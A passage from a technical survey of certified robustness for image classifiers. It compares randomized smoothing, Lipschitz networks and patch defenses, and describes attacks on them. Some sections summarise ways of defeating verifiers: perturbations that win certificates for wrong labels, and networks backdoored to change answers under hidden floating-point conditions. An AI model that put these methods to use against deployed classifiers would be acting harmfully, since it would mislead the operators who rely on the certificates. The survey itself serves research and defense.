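| 2 levels | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 8 levels | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and 29% at a radius of 3, which implies the same accuracies at just under one and two levels. That is still better than certified training, which reached 14% at one level on much smaller images. Eight levels would require a radius of 12.2, which is out of reach. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

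Smoothing did well on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to two pixel levels. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues combined it with a form of adversarial training and reached 62.6% certified accuracy, compared with 54.0% for the best certified training method they listed. Certified training has since moved slightly ahead at two levels, and it is far ahead at eight, with about 36%. Smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover eight levels, and the 2019 networks of Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% even at 1.5.

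A better conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ would not certify a larger ℓ∞ ball. Cohen and colleagues also proved that if we know only the network's votes, the changes that Gaussian noise can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Any larger ℓ∞ ball has corners outside it, so an improvement requires different noise or more information about the network.

### The theorems of 2020

Different noise does work for some norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) used uniform noise to certify ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 40% and 14% for the Laplace noise used earlier. A training method that rewards stable answers raised the uniform-noise results to 55% and 39%. An ℓ1 radius of 4 allows an attacker to change four of an image's 150,528 values from 0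 to 1. Other researchers used discrete noise to certify ℓ0 distance, the number of changed pixels.

For ℓp norms with p above 2, which include ℓ∞, several groups proved in 2020 that no comparable result is possible from the votes alone. The simplest proof is by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that the noise in each pixel value is independent and comes from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. A certificate based on votes has to hold for every classifier that would produce those votes, so one bad classifier is enough to limit it. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

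1. Take a classifier that adds up all the numbers in the image and returns A if the total is below a threshold. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel.
2. Set the threshold so that noisy copies get the label A with probability pA. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its mean, shows that the threshold is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − pA)) above the image's own total.
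3. Let the attacker add ε to every number. These changes all point the same way, so the total rises by εd.
4. Once εd exceeds the distance to the threshold, most noisy copies get the other label. No certificate can therefore exceed an ℓ∞ radius of σ/√(2d(1 − pA)).

The attacker's effect grows with d but the noise grows only with √d, so the radius falls as 1/√d. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the limit is 2.3 brightness levels, while Gaussian noise certifies 0.76. This threefold gap exists mostly because Chebyshev's inequality is loose. A sum of 150,528 independent amounts is close to normally distributed unless their distribution has extreme tails, so the true limit is close to 0.76 for most kinds of noise.

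Uniform noise gives a much smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise, even though its cube shape matches that of an ℓ∞ ball. Kumar and colleagues proved that the radius is below 2√3σ/d, which for σ = 0.5 on ImageNet is about 0.003 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. They also considered whether networks might handle some kinds of noise better, which would raise pA and make up for the loss. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise of various shapes, pA depended almost entirely on the variance.

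Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They consider any noise distribution that is the same around every image and protects every base classifier whose leading class is ahead by some fixed margin. Such noise must look almost the same after the attacker shifts it, because otherwise a classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original and change its answer. The attacker can move a distance of about ε√d to the corners of an ℓ∞ ball in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise must be spread widely along all of them. The variance must therefore grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values.

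Yang and colleagues' theorem is the most general and allows the noise to vary arbitrarily from image to image. To exclude noise that erases the differences between inputs, it requires that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some classifier can still distinguish their noisy copies with a fixed advantage over chance. Under this condition, the ℓ∞ radius that a modest majority of votes can guarantee falls with the dimension d at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

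Hayes proved a similar result for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and Laplace. According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Hayes's bound is loose because of how it measures the distance between distributions.

In some published formulas, the certified radius depends on the dimension d even though d doesn't appear. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists one for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest change to any value. The certified ℓ∞ radius is λ log(1/(2(1 − pA))). This noise changes a typical pixel value by an amount proportional to dλ, so λ must shrink as d grows to keep the noise per value fixed. For a standard deviation of 0.5 per value and pA = 0.99, the radius on ImageNet is about 0.006 levels.

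### Whether larger images can carry more noise

The theorems do not rule out a constant ℓ∞ radius if σ grows with √d. Blum and colleagues expected that so much noise would eventually obscure the image. But a year earlier, Cohen and colleagues had given a reason for hope by proving that doubling an image's side length can double its certified ℓ2 radius. Any smoothed classifier for small images can be used on images with twice the side length by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels and classifying the result. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the large image can carry noise of 2σ while the noise reaching the classifier still has standard deviation σ. The votes therefore stay the same, and the radius doubles.

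The argument holds for ℓ2 distance, but part of the gain comes from the units, because the same visible change covers four times as many pixels on the larger image and so has twice the ℓ2 length. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. Both double, so the ℓ∞ radius stays constant as resolution increases instead of falling.

This is compatible with the theorem by Yang and colleagues because its condition, which they call very mild, is quite strong for ℓ∞ distance. Two photographs that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are a distance of 1 apart. A classifier can be useful without distinguishing them, and noise that grows with √d makes distinguishing them impossible.

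Experiments support the argument. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, increasing the noise in proportion. Certified accuracy at a given ℓ∞ radius hardly changed. They present this as confirmation that the radius is proportional to σ/√d, but it also means that the larger images could still be classified despite the extra noise.

Kumar and colleagues object that enlarged copies are an artificial case, because people use high resolution for tasks that low resolution can't solve. When they tested CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels across, networks at higher resolutions handled the same noise so much better that even the ℓ∞ radius grew. But at σ = 0.25, the typical ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

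The original results by Cohen and colleagues support their argument slightly better, because they use the best σ for each radius. On CIFAR-10, 22% of images were certified at a radius of 1 and 14% at 1.5. On ImageNet, 19% were certified at 2 and 12% at 3. Similar accuracy was therefore possible at about twice the ℓ2 radius, but ImageNet photographs are seven times as wide, so keeping the ℓ∞ radius constant would have required an ℓ2 radius seven times as large. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, and we can't separate the effect of that from the effect of dimension using these figures.

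### Using more information about the network

These theorems all assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares under one kind of noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* therefore argues that the limits come from current certification methods, not from smoothing itself.

An extra measurement can rule out the worst-case classifier that limits the certificate. Suppose a network labels 99% of noisy copies A at σ = 0.5. The worst-case classifier, which is linear, would label only 88% of copies A at σ = 1. If the network labels 97% of them A, the two don't match, so that classifier can be ruled out. Double sampling randomized smoothing uses this idea, collecting votes under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes it as the only approach at that time with both proofs and a possible solution to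 the problem of dimension.

This seems the most promising way around the theorems in principle, since it drops the assumption they all depend on, but it requires more computation. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that used many statistics of the base classifier and was 100 times slower than computing certificates from votes alone.

### Noise that varies between images or pixels

Kumar and colleagues recommended noise that depends on the input. Such noise doesn't meet their own assumption or that of Blum and colleagues, but the theorem by Yang and colleagues still applies.

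Varying the noise between images also creates a problem that grows with dimension. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) points out that two Gaussian distributions with different σ become easier to tell apart as the dimension grows, even if they share a center. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, which varies by only about 0.35 between samples. With σ = 0.51, the length is about 198. A base classifier could therefore detect a 2% change in σ from the length alone and classify the noisy images differently. A certificate that assumes nothing about the classifier has to allow for this, so σ can hardly change between neighbouring images.

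Sun and colleagues' dual randomized smoothing avoids this by proving that σ stays constant inside each certified ball. They also formalized their proofs in Lean, so a computer can check every step. But within the ball their certificate is the ordinary ℓ2 one, with the same conversion to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which converts to eight levels in ℓ∞, they certified 8.8%, compared with 7.3% for a fixed σ of 1. The gain came from fine-tuning the classifier, since variable noise certified only 4.7% with the unmodified classifier that the fixed-σ system used.

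Hong and colleagues drop the assumption by Kumar and colleagues that every pixel gets the same noise, and add less noise where the network needs detail. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, which is wide in the directions with strong noise and narrow in the others. The radius of the largest ordinary ball inside it is the usual radius times the *smallest* noise multiplier, and for ℓ∞ distance it must still be divided by √d. The method can still help if better-placed noise produces more consistent votes. Hong and colleagues report improving certified accuracy by up to 182.6% at large radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That figure is a relative gain and the best of many results, so it may reflect a very low starting accuracy.

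### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggested compressing images before smoothing them, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which images vary most. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* describes theoretical support for this, based on the hypothesis that natural images lie near a surface of much lower dimension. The approach still relies on votes but no longer assumes that the classifier receives noise in every pixel dimension.

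Compression helps by discarding much of the noise, so the classifier can tolerate a larger σ. Averaging blocks of pixels does the same, and both methods remove fine detail along with the noise. But compression doesn't necessarily weaken the attacker. Adding the same amount to every pixel, as in the proof by Kumar and colleagues, only makes the picture brighter, and any sensible compression preserves brightness.

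Dual randomized smoothing, a 2024 method of this kind by Xia and colleagues, splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately. It is unrelated to the method of the same name by Sun and colleagues. Halving the number of pixels increases the ℓ∞ radius implied by a given ℓ2 radius by a factor of only 1.4. A 224 by 224 photograph would have to shrink to 28 by 28 pixels to gain a factor of eight, and few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are easy to recognize at that size.

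## Whether Lipschitz networks gain from scale

A *Lipschitz network* is designed to limit how far its output can move when its input changes. This gives an ℓ2 certificate after a single pass with no random sampling, whereas randomized smoothing needs thousands of passes to certify one image. For years these networks certified far fewer images than smoothing did, and making them larger hardly helped. Researchers disagree about whether more parameters, more data or more computation would change that.

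### A certificate from one pass

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs for two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs. A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is, because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

Suppose such a network scores the predicted class at a and a rival class at b, and an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of δ.

1. The changes in the two scores, Δa and Δb, satisfy Δa² + Δb² ≤ δ², so the gap between the scores shrinks by at most √2 × δ. (In the worst case, a falls and b rises by δ/√2 each.)
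2. The gap therefore stays positive as long as δ is below (a − b)/√2.

The certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.28. Papers on these networks usually report results at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14, which requires a gap of 0.2. This radius is small enough that an attacker could change only one colour value by 36 brightness levels, or every value in a full-sized ImageNet photograph by less than a tenth of a level.

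A large gap guarantees little if the Lipschitz constant is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 erased it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Loose bounds and underfitting

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, and the simplest way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the layers. This bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

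Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does. Many designs therefore force each layer's weights to be orthogonal or nearly so. But enforcing this took a lot of memory and computation, especially for convolutions, and most networks stayed small.

Another problem is that the usual Lipschitz bound is loose for residual blocks, which let ordinary networks become very deep. A residual block with input x outputs x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction, and they rarely do in a space with many dimensions. With K = 1, the bound doubles at every block and reaches 4,096 after twelve.

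Training on such a bound forces a network to be much smoother than necessary, and it may then fail to fit even its training images. ReLU neurons make this worse because they shrink some signals to zero, while the constraint prevents other layers from amplifying them. Most Lipschitz networks therefore use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values without discarding any.

### LiResNet

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, a design that solved the problem with residual blocks by making g a single convolution. The sum of an image and its convolution is itself a convolution, so software can estimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole block directly. LiResNet puts the nonlinear steps between the blocks.

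They also changed the training loss. The earlier loss widened only the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, and with many classes the closest rival kept changing. Early in training on TinyImageNet, it changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images. The new loss widens the gap to all the other classes at once.

LiResNet was the first network with fast deterministic certificates on full-sized ImageNet photographs. It classified 45.6% of unaltered images correctly and certified 35.0% at a radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

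It also gained slightly from depth. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised its certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60%, and plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% to 59.2% at 12 blocks and failed to train at 18.

### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built much larger networks by reducing the computation that orthogonal layers require. An ordinary training step adds a correction to a weight matrix, which usually stops it being orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. Calculating the exact rotation takes a lot of computation, but training steps in large networks are so small that a few terms of a series approximate it closely. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

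LipNeXt also has no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring positions, each block moves a sixteenth of its channels one position up, another sixteenth down, another left and another right. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

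These operations work in low-precision arithmetic, which modern chips perform quickly. A LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. BRONet's results come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The LipNeXt team trained a separate network for each radius.

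| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 51–86 million | none | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet with extra dense layers, 2024 | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | none | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | none | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
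| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | none | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

(The papers disagree about LiResNet's size.)

At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by a large margin of eight points, although nobody had reported a result for BRONet at that radius. BRONet's best figure at 108/255, or about 0.42, was 21.6%, and LipNeXt certified slightly more than that at over twice the radius. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads the best earlier network by only half a point.

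### What each doubling added

The clearest evidence on size comes from LipNeXt networks trained on 400 of ImageNet's classes. Widening a 32-block network from 64 million parameters to a billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each of the four doublings in parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of a plateau. Depth helped less, since going from 32 blocks to 128 at a fixed width quadrupled the parameters but added only 0.6 points.

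On all 1,000 classes, doubling the parameters from one billion to two billion added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. Size therefore helps, contrary to what earlier designs had suggested, but slowly. For comparison, a new training loss alone gave LiResNet 1.3 points at 36/255. This loss stops rewarding images that already have a wide gap, so the network can use its limited capacity on the others.

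### Whether data does more

BRONet gained 3.1 points at 36/255 from two million images produced by a diffusion model. That is slightly more than the difference between BRONet without those images and a LipNeXt network with about twelve times as many parameters.

The effect is larger on CIFAR-10. These are LipNeXt's results there, in per cent:

| Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
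|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When trained without generated images, the larger network certified fewer images than the smaller one at the two larger radii, a sign of overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data gained 6 to 12 points, and doubling the parameters afterwards gained at most another 2.5.

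Researchers explain the benefit of data in two ways. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) thought that Lipschitz networks lacked capacity, since LiResNet could not overfit CIFAR-10. They thought generated images help because they are easier to classify, so the network wastes less capacity on unusual ones. Adding large dense layers to LiResNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 73.4%, which supports the capacity argument. But their final network still depended on generated images, with a certified accuracy of 78.1% with them and only 69.2% without them.

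Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main shortage is data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, without the usual random crops and flips. One network certified almost every training image even at radius 1, so capacity was not the bottleneck, but it did much worse on test images. This reversed their view in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data seemed harder than generalizing.

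They also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Each input is a list of numbers that are either 1 or −1, followed by one tiny number whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can read the tiny number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn how the label depends on all the others. If that rule is arbitrary, the training data must include most of the possible combinations of 1s and −1s, and the number of combinations doubles with every entry in the list.

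CIFAR-10 seems to have a milder version of this problem. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only 2% of the variance remained. An ordinary network trained on what was left still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 9%, no better than guessing.

In Prach and Lampert's experiments on parts of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, with total computation held constant. Extra computation alone added much less. The two explanations are compatible if capacity starts to matter once there is enough data, which is when Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help. The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 fit that expectation.

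Generated images are not a full substitute for new photographs, however. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added them to an older design called LOT. A million images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 64.4% to 68.9%, but ten million raised it only to 69.0%. The likely reason is that the diffusion model had learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so it could add only limited information. (The later pipeline by Hu, Leino and colleagues also brought in outside knowledge, since it discarded doubtful images using a classifier pre-trained on 940 million photographs.)

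Generated data even helped at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where it raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 40.4% to 41.8%.

### The comparison with smoothing

Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At radius 1, the 2022 diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. The diffusion method certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least that share at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt reached 41.2%. On unaltered images, LipNeXt's best accuracy is 57%, compared with almost 89% for the ordinary classifier used in the diffusion method.

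The methods are much closer on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Hu, Leino and colleagues, their network certified 69.5% at radius 0.25 and 35.1% at radius 1, while the 2022 diffusion method certified 79.3% and 35.5%. The best smoothing result at radius 1 was 39.8%.

One of the LipNeXt paper's two main arguments against smoothing is the small chance of a false certificate, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson consider unacceptable for security. They add that reducing this chance takes significantly more noisy copies, but the increase is moderate. If all the copies get the same label, doubling their number reduces the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same certified radius.

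Deterministic certificates can be false too, because of errors in the software:

- *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with tiny weights for which an earlier program, whose method LiResNet uses, rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero. The program then certified every output at any radius.
- Hu, Leino and colleagues found that the public code for another design, SLL, produced layers that were not 1-Lipschitz at all.
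- A common way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

The verified certifier from 2025 is not fully safe either, because it assumes exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports cases in which rounding makes the certifier's certificates false. The paper offers a certifier that accounts for rounding, but so far only for networks of dense ReLU layers. Rounding is a more pressing concern for LipNeXt because it uses low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee is not yet as absolute as the argument against smoothing requires.

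The other argument, that randomized smoothing needs many passes per image, is much stronger. A Lipschitz network certifies each image as it classifies it, so it is the only one of the two methods that could plausibly certify every frame from a car's camera. But Lipschitz networks are both correct and certified at radius 1 on fewer than a quarter of images, which is hardly good enough for use in a car.

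More parameters alone are unlikely to close the gap with smoothing. If each doubling of parameters added 1.3 to 1.8 points, LipNeXt would need 18 to 25 more doublings to reach the 54.3% that smoothing certified in 2022. Even 18 doublings would make it about 260,000 times larger. More data looks more promising, since LipNeXt's ImageNet networks were trained without generated images, and BRONet gained three points from them. Hu and colleagues plan to train LipNeXt on large collections of images paired with text.

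## What attackers can still do outside a certified ball

Even a network with perfect certified accuracy could fail in use. A certificate proves something about only one network, one image and one ball around that image. An attacker can use an image outside the ball, or the ball may contain images that really belong to another class. The computer may not calculate exactly what the proof assumes, and the images that arrive may be unlike the test set.

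### Large changes that people hardly notice

Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that an attacker who makes larger changes can obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. Their attack allowed changes of any size, but required them to be smooth and similar in all three colour channels, so that they look like faint shading. It searched for changes that made the network give the same wrong answer to many noisy copies of the altered picture, because randomized smoothing assigns a large certified radius when those answers agree. In one example, the network classified an altered picture of a black swan as a hook.

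On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. The paper states that altered images get larger radii on average, but its own figures for ImageNet support this only at the weakest noise. At σ = 0.5, the mean radius there was 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for unaltered ones. (Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.)

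They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A certificate did not indicate that an image was unaltered, because about 33% of the altered images were misclassified and certified, while only 28% to 29% of the unaltered images were correctly classified and certified.

None of this contradicts the certification theorems. The original gets a different label from the altered image, so it must lie outside the altered image's certified ball. If the original also has a certificate, the two balls can't overlap, so the distance between the images is at least the sum of the two radii. With the mean radii for CIFAR-10, that sum is 1.12. Changing every value in an image by about five brightness levels moves it that far, and such a change is hard to see if it is smooth.

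Nobody should read a certificate as evidence that a label is right, and Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates remain "technically correct". This is a good defense of the mathematics, but the operator still needs another way to detect larger changes. Publishing the certificates may make detection harder, since *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that they help attackers find smaller successful changes.

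### Changes of true class inside the ball

A larger ball would cover more of these attacks, but it might also include images whose correct label is different. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii. They used a network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

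Researchers looked for images inside the ball that people would read as a different digit. An automated method found a similar training image of another digit and moved the original as far towards it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

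| ℓ∞ radius | Method | Images with a new digit, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The certified network kept the original label for 96% of the automated images at radius 0.4, as the proof implied. But its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid, but it was a mistake to count them as successes, because certified accuracy assumes that every image in the ball has the same true label as the one at its center.

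Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the automatically generated images at radius 0.4 that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, while five robust networks agreed on 8% to 27%. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than ordinary ones. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

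An obvious reply is to choose a smaller radius. The usual radius of 0.3 is evidently too large for MNIST, but the reply is much stronger for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 that reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Both are well above the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, over six times the largest radius researchers usually report results for. At present, the problem hardly matters for photographs, because nobody can certify balls large enough to include such changes.

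Even if certificates improve, no radius will remove both problems: a small ℓp ball leaves out harmless changes, and a large one includes changes that alter the picture's true class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a program could label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. The ℓp distances are far from meeting this standard.

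### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. A network performs millions of operations, and the rounding errors can change which class it assigns to an input.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to refute certificates from a complete verifier. They dimmed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the verifier could only just certify them, then found images inside the certified ball that the network, when run, classified differently. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures even for the exact certificates of linear classifiers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in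 *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case in which randomized smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8.

Such errors seem negligible for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes a search for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers. The search found some at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but none among the test images at the radii people use in practice.

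When an adversary controlled the weights, however, the certifier issued false certificates. The adversary added huge constants inside the network that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.3% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same alteration produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

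Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that can detect the computer they are running on. A program's rounding errors depend on its numerical precision and the order in which it adds numbers. The networks behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their answers when the precision or order matches a hidden trigger. Every verifier the group tested gave wrong results on these networks, including verifiers that handle their own rounding errors correctly, because those still prove properties only of the network in exact arithmetic.

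The repair is to bound the rounding error over the whole ball and require the gap between the class scores to exceed that bound. The certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* does this and issued no certificates at the standard radii for the altered networks. In its most precise mode, the correction reduced certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. At 16-bit precision it certified nothing. The repair for smoothing affects performance much less. Voráček and Hein report that it runs at essentially the same speed and gives very similar certificates for images with whole-number brightness levels.

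These repairs assume that the computer rounds in a standard way. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, might make proofs hold on real machines. Rounding is probably little threat to an operator who trained the network in-house, but it is a real problem for a company that accepts a stranger's network because it passed a verifier.

### Inputs unlike the test set

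Certified accuracy predicts performance only on images drawn in the same way as the test set. Suppose a car's image classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% by day and 20% at night. On a test set with 10% night pictures, the average is 56%. In winter, when half the pictures might be taken at night, the average falls to 40%, although every certificate is still valid. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter has an even greater advantage, because they can pick an uncertified one regardless of the average.

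The ACAS Xu proofs don't have this problem, and a system that verifies each picture as it arrives can avoid it too. Such a system may certify fewer unfamiliar pictures and so abstain more often.

ProxC, Zargarbashi and colleagues' fast substitute for smoothing, reintroduces the assumption because it relies on a calibration set, which must exclude the network's training images. Even then, the limit on false approvals holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed it.

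### Certificates for stickers and other patches

An attacker with a printed sticker can change a small part of a picture completely but can't touch the rest. PatchCleanser, a defense from 2022, certifies against such patches by covering parts of the image:

1. It chooses a set of masks so that a patch of the assumed size, wherever it is, lies completely under at least one of them.
2. To certify a clean image, it classifies the image under every pair of masks. The image gets a certificate if the answer is always the correct label.
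3. To classify an image that may contain a patch, it first applies each mask alone. If a mask changes the network's answer, it adds every possible second mask. It returns the new answer if no second mask changes it again, and otherwise keeps the original answer.

For a certified image, the model always predicts the right label when a mask hides the patch, because only parts of the clean image remain visible. A wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label.

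PatchCleanser certifies images against adversarial patches and loses little accuracy on unaltered ones. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a vision transformer, it classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defense. It certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCURE, a faster successor, certified 53.4% against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, also about 2%. These results, against an attack that people can carry out in the street, are much better than those certified training has achieved on ImageNet.

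Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.5%, for their method, which applies only one mask at a time. Every possible patch lies under k of the masks. If the predictions on the masked copies differ, the method returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the most common class if there is none. This rule doesn't seem safe in the worst case. If one more masked copy also got the right label, that label would appear k + 1 times, and the method could return a wrong majority class instead. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore the safer figure.

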